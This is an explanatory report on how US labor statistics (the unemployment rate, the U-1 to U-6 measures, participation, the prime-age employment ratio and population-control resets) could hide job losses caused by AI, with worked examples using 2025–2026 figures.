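# Choosing labor market indicators that will not hide the effects of AI

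## What labor statistics count and how an effect of AI could escape them

Labor market indicators are statistics about who works, for how many hours and for what pay. Governments use them to judge the state of the economy and to decide when people without work need help. The best known in the United States is the unemployment rate, which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier.

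Artificial intelligence (AI) that takes over part of a job may lead an employer to want fewer people, or the same people for fewer hours or less pay. Nobody knows how large this effect will be. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, describes a split between economists who expect modest effects on employment in the near term and AI developers and other economists who warn of large ones within one to five years. Whoever is right, the unemployment rate could stay low even as demand for labor falls, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Masking occurs when an indicator holds steady or improves during such a fall.

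### How the household survey sorts people

American figures about people, as opposed to jobs, come mostly from the Current Population Survey, or household survey. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month and ask what everyone aged 16 and over did in one particular week, usually the one containing the 12th. They never ask whether anybody is unemployed. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, a computer assigns each person a status from the answers to a fixed run of questions, roughly these:

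1. Did the person do any work for pay or profit that week? Any amount makes them employed. So does a job from which they were temporarily absent (through illness, vacation or a strike, for instance), or 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business.
2. If not, are they on layoff and expecting their employer to call them back? Then they are unemployed, whether or not they are looking for anything else.
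3. If not, did they take an active step to find work in the past four weeks, such as contacting an employer or sending an application, and could they have started a job that week? If both, they are unemployed.
4. Everyone else is outside the labor force. Most are retired, studying or looking after a family, but some want a job and are not looking for one.

In labor statistics, work takes priority over job search, and job search over all other activities. A high school student without a job who applies to a burger restaurant therefore counts as unemployed, while a bookseller who loses her job on the Wednesday of the survey week and spends Thursday sending applications counts as employed.

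Taking a training course or reading job advertisements does not count as active job search, so the unemployment count can miss people who lose work to AI. Suppose a translator's clients switch to software, and the translator spends the autumn retraining without applying anywhere. The survey counts the translator as outside the labor force, not as unemployed. If the same translator does four hours of paid editing in the survey week, the survey counts them as employed.

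The survey also excludes active-duty members of the armed forces and residents of institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The remaining adults make up the civilian noninstitutional population, which is the base for the rates below.

### What the payroll survey counts instead

The second monthly source is the Current Employment Statistics survey, or payroll survey, which goes to about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It measures the number of jobs, the average workweek and average hourly pay in each industry. It does not cover people without jobs, so it cannot be used to calculate an unemployment rate.

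*Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains that the household survey counts employed people, while the payroll survey counts jobs. A cashier with two employers is counted once in the household survey and twice in the payroll survey, so if one employer replaces the cashier with a machine, only the payroll count falls. The payroll survey also excludes farm workers, household staff, people on unpaid leave and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. A copywriter who loses an agency job and turns freelance therefore disappears from the payroll count but stays employed in the household survey. If AI pushed many people from staff jobs into freelance work, the payroll count should fall relative to the household count. The gap would be an imperfect guide to that shift, since some respondents to the household survey wrongly report independent contractors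 as employees.

### Three rates and how they fit together

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates three rates from the household survey's counts. The October 2026 counts, from the bureau's report *The Employment Situation* (2026), are in millions of people.

| Rate | Formula | October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ labor force | 7.068 ÷ 170.683 | 4.1% |
| Participation rate | labor force ÷ population | 170.683 ÷ 275.682 | 61.9% |
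| Employment ratio | employed ÷ population | 163.615 ÷ 275.682 | 59.3% |

The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed (163.615 + 7.068 = 170.683). The employed are therefore the labor force multiplied by one minus the unemployment rate, and dividing both sides by the population gives an identity:

employment ratio = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The employment ratio always equals the participation rate times one minus the unemployment rate. With the October figures, 0.6191 × (1 − 0.0414) = 0.5935. If participation falls, the employment ratio can fall while the unemployment rate stays the same, so the unemployment rate alone can mask the decline.

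Suppose a million of October's workers had lost their jobs. If all of them had looked for new ones, the unemployment rate would have risen from 4.14 percent to 4.7 percent. If none had looked, it would have risen only to 4.17 percent, a change too small to notice. The employment ratio would have dropped to 59.0 percent either way.

According to the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent between November 2025 and November 2026. Over the same year the employment ratio, the share of adults in work, also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. By the identity, lower unemployment added about 0.3 points to the ratio and lower participation took away about 0.6. Anyone who watched only the unemployment rate would have concluded that the labor market had improved. These figures are not evidence about AI. An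 aging population lowers participation by itself, which is a reason to prefer a ratio for ages 25 to 54. The Bureau also updates its population estimates every January, so the two Novembers are not perfectly comparable.

### The ways weaker demand can appear

An employer who needs less labor has several options, and workers have several ways to respond. Each should disturb a different statistic first.

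| Form of adjustment | What should move first | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Weekly new claims for unemployment insurance | Rises, if those who lose jobs look for others |
| Fewer hires | Monthly job openings and hires | Rises slowly, as new job seekers search for longer |
| Shorter hours | Average workweek; number of people working part time against their wishes | None |
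| Lower pay | Average hourly earnings | None |
| Moves to worse jobs | No official count | None |
| Exit from the labor force | Monthly flow from work to outside the labor force, then the participation rate | Almost none if people leave from a job; falls if they leave from unemployment |

Half of these effects leave the unemployment rate unchanged because the person still has a job. There is no strong reason to expect AI to act mainly through layoffs, though they are the easiest effect to see and public discussion of AI and work tends to focus on them. A firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. In October 2026, American employers made 5.4 million hires against 5.2 million separations (quits, layoffs and other departures), according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). If hires had been 4 percent lower, the net gain would have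 disappeared without any additional layoffs.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost as much as human workers, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, entirely through reduced hiring and without any layoffs. When AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 points, and layoffs accounted for more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did. The rise was smaller because cheaper AI led firms to expand. The simulation cannot predict what will happen in a real economy, but it shows that a count of layoffs could stay at zero during a large displacement of workers.

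Unemployment insurance claims would not help in that case, because a graduate who never gets a first job cannot file one. Job openings and hires are better indicators, and at present they show no sign of a general collapse. The share of jobs standing open rose from a low of 4 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October, led by finance and professional services, as Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. AI can do much of the work in those fields. However, the hiring rate held steady, and an opening reflects at most an intention to hire.

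Hours can fall before headcount does because cutting a shift is cheaper and easier to reverse than firing someone. In October the number of part-time workers who wanted full-time work jumped by 339,000, nearly all because of slack business. In November it fell by 384,000. The average workweek was 34.4 hours in both months. An analyst who read October's jump as the start of a trend would have had to retract that conclusion four weeks later.

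Moves to worse jobs are the hardest to track. An accountant who becomes a delivery driver counts as employed before and after the move. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that no official statistic covers the total number of underemployed people, because there are no objective criteria that a monthly survey could use. The nearest substitute is the wage records that employers send to state agencies, which researchers can use to follow a worker's earnings from one employer to the next.

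More people go from having a job to being outside the labor force than the headline figures suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) tracks people from one month's interview to the next. Between September and October, 4.87 million people went from having a job to being outside the labor force, and 1.56 million went from having a job to being unemployed. So about three in four of those who left work were not looking for it by the next interview. Much of this is ordinary turnover, such as retirement or the end of a student job, and 5.03 million people moved from outside the labor force directly into a job. But displaced workers who leave the labor force could be hard to notice in a flow this large.

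### What makes an indicator useful

Five properties determine how useful an indicator is for detecting the effects of AI. One is coverage, meaning whose work the indicator includes. Unemployment insurance claims have poor coverage, since only about a third of unemployed Americans received regular benefits in the decade to 2015. The payroll survey misses most freelancers, and the household survey misses prisoners.

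Resistance to masking is the most important property of a labor market indicator and the one people check least. An indicator has this property if a real fall in the demand for labor must make it worse. The unemployment rate fails this test because it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed. Average pay can fail because it rises among the remaining workers when the lowest-paid lose their jobs. A national total can fail because a loss in one group is too small to move it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found falling employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The research found no such disruption among older workers or in less exposed occupations, and only small changes in the aggregate.

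Indicators can also make AI's effects look worse than they are. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that lost jobs enter the statistics before new ones do, because new lines of business begin as a founder's unpaid time, contract work or platform work and reach a payroll only later. If that is right, the statistics could overstate displacement for years, and the payroll survey would overstate it more than the household survey, which counts the self-employed.

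Labor statistics involve tradeoffs among speed, precision and detail. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviews the federal sources. Insurance claims come out weekly, and the payroll and household surveys monthly. The linked wage records arrive after four to six months and identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, while tax data can take a year or more. A monthly change in jobs must reach about 122,000 in the payroll survey to be statistically significant, and a change in employment must reach about 650,000 in the household survey. The fall in the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November is well within the margin of error.

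The fifth property is whether a change can be traced to AI, and here almost every official series fails.

### Detecting a change and attributing it

Detection means establishing that something in the labor market has changed by more than chance would explain, and attribution means establishing that AI caused the change. Decisions differ in how much evidence of each they require. If fewer people have work, the case for income support does not depend on the cause. The cause does matter for a program to retrain people out of occupations that AI threatens, because if high interest rates caused the slump, the old jobs may come back.

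Detecting a change in job postings does not establish that AI caused it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* discusses work that found a steeper fall in postings in occupations more exposed to AI. But the fall began in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and its timing fits the rise in interest rates better.

Published indices of AI activity do not solve this problem. The best-known one for labor, from OECD.AI, compares the growth of AI-skilled hiring with the growth of all hiring. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index rises both when AI hiring grows and when other hiring shrinks, and that its publisher does not release the two counts. The paper proves that comparing such an index with employment can show a positive or negative relationship when AI has no effect,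 and no relationship when it has one. The unemployment rate is a ratio with a similar ambiguity, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the numerator and the denominator, so anyone can check which of them changed.

A study that detects no effect of AI on employment has not necessarily shown that there is none. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. If all of that time turned into lost employment, it would amount to very roughly 2 to 4 million jobs. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether studies that found no clear decline could exclude even this extreme case. They re-estimated a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab and found that the data were compatible with values up to 0.39, on a scale where the extreme case scores 0.36, so the comparison could not rule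 it out. The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that hours of AI use are proportional to measured exposure, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results, but it still makes these null results hard to treat as reassurance.

Better attribution would need records that connect a firm's use of AI with what happens to its workers. The Census Bureau already asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, and it keeps linked wage records. As Beech notes, however, it has not joined the two sets of data. The AI question also allows only a yes or a no. The Department of Labor has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to produce regular analysis of jobs that AI displaces.

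## The unemployment rate and the people it leaves out

If a million people lost their jobs, the effect on the unemployment rate would depend on how many of them looked for new ones. Based on the October 2026 figures, the rate would rise from 4.1 to 4.7 percent if all of them did, but only to 4.2 percent if none did.

If none of the million people who lose work look for another job, the unemployment rate rises slightly, to 4.2 percent, only because the labor force is smaller. The rise would disappear if about 43,000 of the people who were already unemployed also stopped looking. If 300,000 of them stopped looking, fewer than one in twenty, the rate would fall to 4.0 percent even though a million fewer people had work that month.

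The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November, and analysts disagreed about whether this was good news. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that unemployment fell for "the wrong reason", a drop of about 178,000 in the labor force. Rainey also quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the same report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have jobs.

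*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports an unrounded unemployment rate of 4.03 percent. Together with the fall of 178,000 in the labor force, this implies that the number of unemployed people fell by roughly 200,000 while the number of employed people barely changed. Those 200,000 job seekers may have given up looking, or they may have found work while about as many workers retired, and the unemployment rate would be the same in either case.

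### The six official measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes five other measures alongside the official rate, which it labels U-3. Some are narrower and some are broader.

| Measure | Who it counts | October 2026, in millions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 3.205 ÷ 170.683 | 1.9% |
| U-2 | Unemployed people who lost a job or completed a temporary one | 3.166 ÷ 170.683 | 1.9% |
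| U-3 | All unemployed people | 7.068 ÷ 170.683 | 4.1% |
| U-4 | The unemployed plus discouraged workers | (7.068 + 0.448) ÷ (170.683 + 0.448) | 4.4% |
| U-5 | The unemployed plus all marginally attached people | (7.068 + 1.639) ÷ (170.683 + 1.639) | 5.1% |
| U-6 | Everyone in U-5 plus people working part time for economic reasons | (7.068 + 1.639 + 4.840) ÷ (170.683 + 1.639) | 7.9% |

Marginally attached people want a job, could take one, and have looked within the past 12 months but not within the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are the marginally attached people whose reason for no longer looking has to do with the job market, so the 1.639 million marginally attached people already include the 448,000 discouraged workers. Both groups are outside the labor force, so an unemployment rate that counts either one must add it to the denominator as well as the numerator.

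People who work part time for economic reasons want full-time work, but their employer has cut their hours or they could find only a part-time job. The labor force already includes them as employed, so U-6 adds them only to the numerator. U-6 gives someone who works 30 hours a week and wants 40 the same weight as someone with no work.

### Why so few people count as discouraged

In October, 6.024 million people outside the labor force wanted a job. Only about one in thirteen of them counted as discouraged, because people must meet three other conditions to be classified that way.

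The requirement to have searched for work within the past year excludes the most people. In 2024, an average of 5.590 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Persons not in the labor force by desire and availability for work*. Of these, 3.375 million, or 60 percent, had not looked for one in the previous year. People must also be available to start work. In October 2026, 1.639 million people met both conditions and so were marginally attached.

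The last condition is the reason for not looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people as discouraged if they think there is no work, could not find any, lack the schooling or training, or expect employers to reject them because of their age or for other discriminatory reasons. It puts people who cite school, family duties, ill health or transportation, and those whose reason the survey did not establish, in a residual group of other marginally attached people. In October that group was more than twice as large as the discouraged group.

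These distinctions would matter a lot if AI displaced office workers. A bookkeeper who has stopped applying because she lacks the training for available jobs is a discouraged worker. If she enrolls in a course to get that training, her reason for not looking becomes school, and she drops out of U-4. Once a year has passed since her last application, she drops out of U-5 and U-6 too, even if she still wants a job. The broader measures could therefore rise after a wave of job losses and then fall again even if no one had found work.

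The table below applies each measure to the million lost jobs, assuming that none of the people who lost them had been working part time for economic reasons. All figures are percentages.

| What the million people do | U-3 | U-4 | U-5 | U-6 | Employment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their jobs (actual October figures) | 4.14 | 4.39 | 5.05 | 7.86 | 59.35 |
| Lose their jobs and search | 4.73 | 4.98 | 5.63 | 8.44 | 58.99 |
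| Search, then stop because they think there is no work | 4.17 | 4.98 | 5.63 | 8.44 | 58.99 |
| Search, then stop in order to study or look after family | 4.17 | 4.42 | 5.63 | 8.44 | 58.99 |
| Never search at all | 4.17 | 4.42 | 5.08 | 7.91 | 58.99 |

If the million people never look for work, every measure from U-3 to U-6 rises by less than a tenth of a point. The broader measures are good at counting people who tried to find work and failed, but little better than the official rate at counting people who went straight from a job into retraining or early retirement.

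### What a hiring freeze does to the rate

The unemployment rate does respond to weak hiring, with a delay. The number of unemployed people depends on how many join the pool each month and on how long each of them stays. Suppose 1.2 percent of workers lose or leave a job each month and start looking, while 28 percent of unemployed people find one. Ignoring moves into and out of the labor force, the rate settles where the two flows balance:

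unemployment rate = 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 28) = 4.1 percent

If employers hire less, so that only 24 percent of the unemployed find work each month, but no additional people lose their jobs, the unemployment rate settles at 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 24), or 4.8 percent. That is a slightly larger rise than a million layoffs would cause if the laid-off workers all searched for new jobs. The average search lengthens from 3.6 months to 4.2. The rise is gradual, and after one month the rate would be only 4.3 percent. Much of the rise never appears if people stop searching instead of continuing for longer than they used to.

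When firms stop hiring but keep their staff, it hurts people who don't have a job yet. Something like this happened in 2025. Fortune (2025) described "a virtual hiring freeze" without many private-sector layoffs. The number of unemployed had risen by more than 700,000 in a year, and Jeffrey Roach of LPL Financial attributed the latest jump to people entering the labor force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' significance tests on its November 2025 figures are consistent with his explanation. The rise in reentrants, people returning to the labor force to look for work, was statistically significant over every period tested, while the rise in job losers was not significant over any of them.

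Unemployment fell for most groups in 2026. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the number of unemployed job losers fell from 3.56 to 3.17 million, and the number of unemployed reentrants from 2.62 to 2.30 million. The number of new entrants, who are looking for their first job, was 765,000 at the start and 778,000 at the end. The margin of error on that change is around 150,000, so the figures cannot establish that the number rose, but they show no sign of the decline seen in the other groups. In October the unemployment rate was 7.5 percent at ages 20 to 24 and 3.6 percent at ages 25 to 54. Young people usually have higher unemployment, so studies that compare occupations are needed to tell whether AI has widened the gap.

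Long-term unemployment is easy to misread. In November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million people who had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, or 24.3 percent of the unemployed. By October 2026 the count was 1.96 million, or 27.6 percent. In November 2026 the share reached 28.0 percent, its highest since December 2021, and the median length of unemployment rose to a five-year high of 12.2 weeks.

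Berger argues that these last two figures are misleading. Nearly all of the fall in unemployment over the past year was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less. With fewer of them among the unemployed, the typical search is longer, even though the number of long searches has hardly changed. The arithmetic is right, so the number of long-term unemployed is a better guide than their share. U-1 avoids the problem because its denominator is the whole labor force, and it stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 percent from June to October.

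Berger also takes the pattern as a sign of an improving job market, which is less certain. Short-term unemployment falls when people find jobs quickly, but it also falls when few people lose jobs or start looking. The number of long-term unemployed stayed flat in a year when the headline rate fell by half a point, which suggests that people who had been out of work for months gained little from the recovery.

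### Winship's defense of the unemployment rate

*What's behind Declining Male Labor Force Participation* (Winship 2017), a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives the most detailed argument that the official unemployment rate works as intended. It starts from what looks like a clear case of masking. The unemployment rate was 4.6 percent in both September 1998 and November 2016, but the share of men aged 25 to 54 without work rose from 11 to 15 percent between those dates, mainly because more of them were inactive, meaning outside the labor force.

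Winship argues that most of the additional inactive men did not want jobs. Since 1994, discouraged workers have usually made up 2 or 3 percent of inactive prime-age men, and always less than 6 percent. Winship estimates that about a quarter of inactive prime-age men wanted a job in 2014, about the same share as in 1993. Men who wanted a job accounted for only 27 percent of the rise in inactivity between 1969 and 2014. The largest group of inactive men reported a disability, and Winship thinks easier access to disability benefits explains much of that increase.

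Winship also argues that if employers had come to want these men less, the men's pay should have dropped, but the median man's hourly compensation was 23 percent higher than in 1967 after inflation. The paper also reports that none of the broader measures, U-4 to U-6, had risen more than the official rate since they began in 1994. Winship concludes that the unemployment rate understates how many people are out of work against their will but reliably tracks changes in the strength of the labor market.

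To increase public trust in the figures, Winship suggests that policymakers consider a new rate called "U5b", which would add everyone outside the labor force who wants a job to both the unemployed and the labor force, whether or not they have looked for work in the past year. In October 2026 the rate was 7.4 percent, or (7.068 + 6.024) ÷ (170.683 + 6.024), with the figures in millions. Between June and October, U5b stayed between 7.3 and 7.5 percent and the official rate stayed between 4.1 and 4.2 percent, so both showed little change.

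Recent data on inactivity also fit Winship's view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People not in the labor force and multiple jobholders by sex* shows that the number of people outside the labor force rose from 103.0 to 105.3 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while the number of them who wanted a job fell from 5.79 to 5.63 million. Some of the change in totals reflects new population estimates in January, and Berger points out that the labor force grew slightly over the past year in a series that corrects for them. The think tank Demos, which criticizes the official rate for leaving out people who want work, still agrees that most people outside the labor force are there by choice.

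The White House Council of Economic Advisers argued in 2016 that weaker demand was behind the decline in men's participation. Winship's evidence on pay does not rule this out, because it covers only men who still had jobs. If the lowest-paid men left work, average and median pay would rise even if no employer paid more. Winship accepts that pay near the bottom might have fallen if the data had included the men who had left.

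The similar movement of U-3 through U-6 is weaker evidence than it looks because the measures overlap so much. The officially unemployed make up 94 percent of the numerator of U-4 and 52 percent of the numerator of U-6. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) notes that the six measures generally follow similar trends. They would also have moved together in the case above, where a million people lost their jobs and never searched, so their agreement cannot rule out a problem.

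The biggest difficulty is defining what it means to want a job. Winship acknowledges that some men who don't want to work at current wages would come back if a tighter labor market raised pay. So when people say they don't want a job, their answer partly reflects demand for workers. The monthly flows suggest that these answers are not very firm either. In September 2026, 5.79 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, and by October 5.03 million people had moved from outside the labor force into jobs. If all of them had come from the group who wanted a job, 87 percent of that group would have found work in a month, which is not believable. Some of the moves are probably recording errors, but many people who took jobs must have said a month earlier that they did not want one.

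In *More Than the Unemployment Rate*, a guide from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Ajilore (2025) recommends also watching participation, the employment ratio, and the gap between U-3 and U-6. A wide gap is meant to show that many people want more work than they have. The gap jumped in the recession that began in 2007 and started to narrow only after 2012. The Center for American Progress (2026) made a similar argument about May 2026, when it saw signs of weakness in the broader measures while the official rate held steady at 4.3 percent. However, people working part time for economic reasons accounted for 2.8 of the gap's 3.7 points in October, so the gap mostly reflects a shortage of hours and would be a poor way to detect people leaving the labor force.

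Winship is probably right about ordinary recessions, in which most people who lose jobs look for new ones and the unemployment rate rises. But the paper's data cover prime-age men and mostly end in 2014, and its conclusion holds for AI only if the people AI displaces also look for work. A 55-year-old claims adjuster who retires early, or a graduate who stays in school because there are no junior jobs, would not be looking for work.

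U5b would be an easy improvement, since the Bureau already publishes the inputs every month. In the million-jobs example, it would rise from 7.4 to 8.0 percent as long as the people affected still wanted work, even if they had never applied for a job. If they said they did not want work, it would hardly change. It would also miss people with a disability that rules out work for the next six months, because interviewers have not asked them since 1993 whether they want a job.

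### Functional unemployment

The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, a research group that thinks official statistics make the economy look better than it is, publishes a "True Rate of Unemployment." This rate was 24.9 percent in July 2026, when the official rate was 4.1 percent (Ma, *The official jobless rate is so low the Fed thinks the economy*, 2026). It counts people the institute calls functionally unemployed: the jobless, people who want full-time work but can't find it, and people who earn poverty wages. The cutoff for poverty wages is $26,000 a year in 2025 dollars (Georgia CEO, *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute*, 2026).

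Most of the difference comes from low pay. In July the official count had 6.9 million unemployed people and 4.8 million working part time for economic reasons, together about 7 percent of the labor force. If the institute's categories match these reasonably well, the other 18 points are people who have the hours they want but earn very little. Low pay is a serious problem, but it is different from being out of work, and calling the total a "true rate" confuses the two.

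Gene Ludwig, the institute's chairman, argues that functional unemployment is rising while participation falls, and that the labor market may be losing strength despite the headline rate. Functional unemployment rose by 1.3 points between March and July, but it had been 24.8 percent in November 2025, so the rise mostly reversed an earlier dip. In July it rose 1.6 points for women and fell 0.9 points for men, and swings that large in a single month suggest considerable noise.

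The advantage of functional unemployment for tracking AI is that it counts people who move into low-paid work. An accountant who becomes a delivery driver on $24,000 a year is counted, but none of the six official measures would record the change if she worked the hours she wanted. If a million well-paid workers made a similar move, functional unemployment would rise from 24.9 to 25.5 percent.

This measure can hide job losses among low-paid workers because its numerator already includes them. If a million of them lost their jobs and searched for new ones, the rate would not change. If they stopped looking, the numerator and the labor force would each shrink by a million, and the rate would fall to about 24.5 percent. The official rate would edge up in that case, so this measure masks the losses more than the official rate does.

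The institute also publishes the share of the working-age population that is not functionally employed, which was 53.8 percent in July. This figure still includes people who leave the labor force, so it would not fall when they left. But it also would not rise when someone on poverty wages lost their job. Neither total is much use for detecting AI's effects unless an analyst can separate low pay from lack of work and see which changed.

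## The share of prime-age adults in work

The prime-age employment ratio is the share of people aged 25 to 54 in the civilian noninstitutional population who have a job. It does not depend on who counts as looking for work. In November 2026 it was 80.7 percent.

A person without a job lowers the ratio by the same amount whether they are looking for work, studying or staying at home, so the ratio cannot rise just because people stop looking. It rises only if more people have work or if people without work leave the population it covers, for instance by emigrating, going to prison or turning 55. Suppose again that a million people lose their jobs, all of them of prime age. That age group has roughly 130 million people, so the ratio falls from 80.7 to about 79.9 percent.

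The ratio for all adults doesn't depend on job search either, but it includes many people whom nobody expects to work. The Dangerous Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that this ratio falls when more people retire, even if the labor market is strong. The prime-age ratio leaves out most students by starting at 25 and most retirees by stopping at 54, but it covers slightly less than half of all adults.

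The ratio falls sharply when many people lose work. It fell from 80.6 percent in January 2020 to 69.6 percent in April, in the first weeks of the pandemic, according to The Dangerous Economist (2025).

### How aging lowers the overall ratio

The overall employment ratio is an average of the ratios for each age group, weighted by the group's share of the population. Any change in it splits exactly into a part that comes from within the groups and a part that comes from the mix of groups:

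change in overall ratio = Σ (average share × change in group's ratio) + Σ (average group ratio × change in share)

Each average is the midpoint between the starting and final values, and Σ is the sum over all groups. In the invented example below, one percent of the population moves from the middle group to the oldest.

| Age group | Share of population | Employment ratio | Within-group part | Mix part |
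|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 14% → 14% | 50% → 49% | 0.14 × −1 = −0.14 | 0 |
| 25 to 54 | 48% → 47% | 80% → 80.5% | 0.475 × 0.5 = +0.24 | 80.25 × −0.01 = −0.80 |
| 55 and over | 38% → 39% | 37% → 37% | 0 | 37 × 0.01 = +0.37 |
| All adults | 100% | 59.5% → 59.1% | +0.10 | −0.43 |

The overall ratio falls by about a third of a point even though prime-age employment rises. The prime-age ratio alone correctly shows that people in mid-career are no less likely to be working, but it leaves out the one-point drop among people under 25, so the full calculation is better when there is time to do it.

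### The January reset of the population estimates

The household survey interviews a sample of people, each of whom stands for a few thousand others. Their answers have to add up to population totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, called population controls, which the Census Bureau supplies. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics switches to the Census Bureau's newest estimates but does not revise the earlier months.

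Comparisons across January mix real changes with corrections to old population estimates. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* notes that over a decade the official population mostly grew by 120,000 to 220,000 a month, except in January, when it sometimes dropped by 650,000 or more.

The 2026 reset hardly changed the estimated size of the population but changed its makeup a lot. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the new estimates had 1.5 million fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and 1.3 million more women, particularly aged 65 and over. Applying them to December 2025 lowered the labor force and the number of employed people by 1.4 million each. It also lowered the participation rate and the employment ratio by just under half a percentage point each, but did not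 change the unemployment rate.

Nobody's answer to the survey had changed, so the 0.47-point fall in the employment ratio came entirely from a change in the population mix. The decomposition shows this only if the groups are fine enough. A split by sex alone attributes just 0.05 points to the smaller share of men. The other 0.42 points look like falling employment among men and among women, but they came from changes that the new estimates made to the mix of ages and races within each sex.

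The reset led to errors in much of the commentary on the November 2026 jobs report. Rainey, for example, wrote that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. The Bureau says analysts can remove the reset's effect by subtracting it from the published change, and the table does this with unrounded figures. The table's November 2026 figures are partly estimates based on October's counts and the reported changes.

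| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Published change | Effect of the reset | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force (millions) | 171.57 | 170.51 | −1.07 | −1.42 | +0.35 |
| Participation rate (%) | 62.47 | 61.82 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.19 |
| Employment ratio (%) | 59.62 | 59.33 | −0.29 | −0.47 | +0.18 |

Without the reset, the labor force grew by about 350,000. Berger gets a similar figure, 337,000, from an experimental series in which the Bureau spreads the correction over the earlier months. The share of adults in work also changes direction, from a fall over the year in the published figures to a rise of about 0.2 points in the corrected ones. Participation did fall, but by less than a third of the published amount.

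The reset also affects historical records. In May 2026, Malay Mail (2026) reported that participation had dropped to its lowest since the mid-1970s, excluding the pandemic. Nearly half a percentage point of that drop came from correcting errors that had built up since the 2020 census, so participation had been lower than the published figures for some time.

This problem affects the prime-age ratio much less because most of the 2026 correction moved people between age groups. Still, prime-age men are roughly ten percentage points more likely to work than prime-age women, so removing a million men from the group would lower its ratio by about 0.04 percentage points.

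### Did people give up looking in 2026?

For several months, 2026 looked like a clear case of masking. Between February and July, the unemployment rate fell from 4.4 to 4.1 percent, while the number of people with jobs fell by 735,000 and the labor force shrank by 1.39 million. Both months use the new population estimates, so the reset cannot explain these declines. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* that by September the six-month fall in participation was among the fastest in nearly eight decades of data, and that experts could not agree on the cause.

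Demos' *Unemployment Is Down. But the Labor Market May Be Weaker* (2026) warned that July's slight fall in unemployment partly reflected people leaving the labor force, which shrank by 264,000 that month. It also reported that participation had fallen faster among Black women than in the population as a whole in every month since March.

Economist Justin Wolfers disagreed in *No, Unemployment Isn't Falling Because Workers Are Giving Up* (2026), arguing that most of the decline in participation comes from Americans moving into the ages when people work less. He points to the prime-age ratio, which he describes as basically flat for three or four years. He also says that employment rates within other demographic groups have been mostly flat, which leaves the changing demographic mix as the explanation for the overall fall.

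The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (August 2026) falls between the two. It attributes most of the drop in the first half of the year to the statistical correction and an aging population, but also finds a sharp drop among prime-age workers.

The table compares the monthly rates in percent. The prime-age figures are from The Daily Economy's *How Concerning Are the February Jobs Numbers?* (2026) for February, the St. Louis Fed's FRED database (2026) for June to October, and Berger for November. November's participation rate and overall employment ratio are from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), and the remaining figures are from the Bureau's monthly reports.

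| 2026 | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Employment ratio, all adults | Employment ratio, prime age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4.4 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 80.7 |
| June | 4.2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 80.2 |
| July | 4.1 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 80.4 |
| August | 4.1 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 80.4 |
| September | 4.2 | 61.8 | 59.2 | 80.7 |
| October | 4.1 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 80.7 |
| November | 4.0 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 80.7 |

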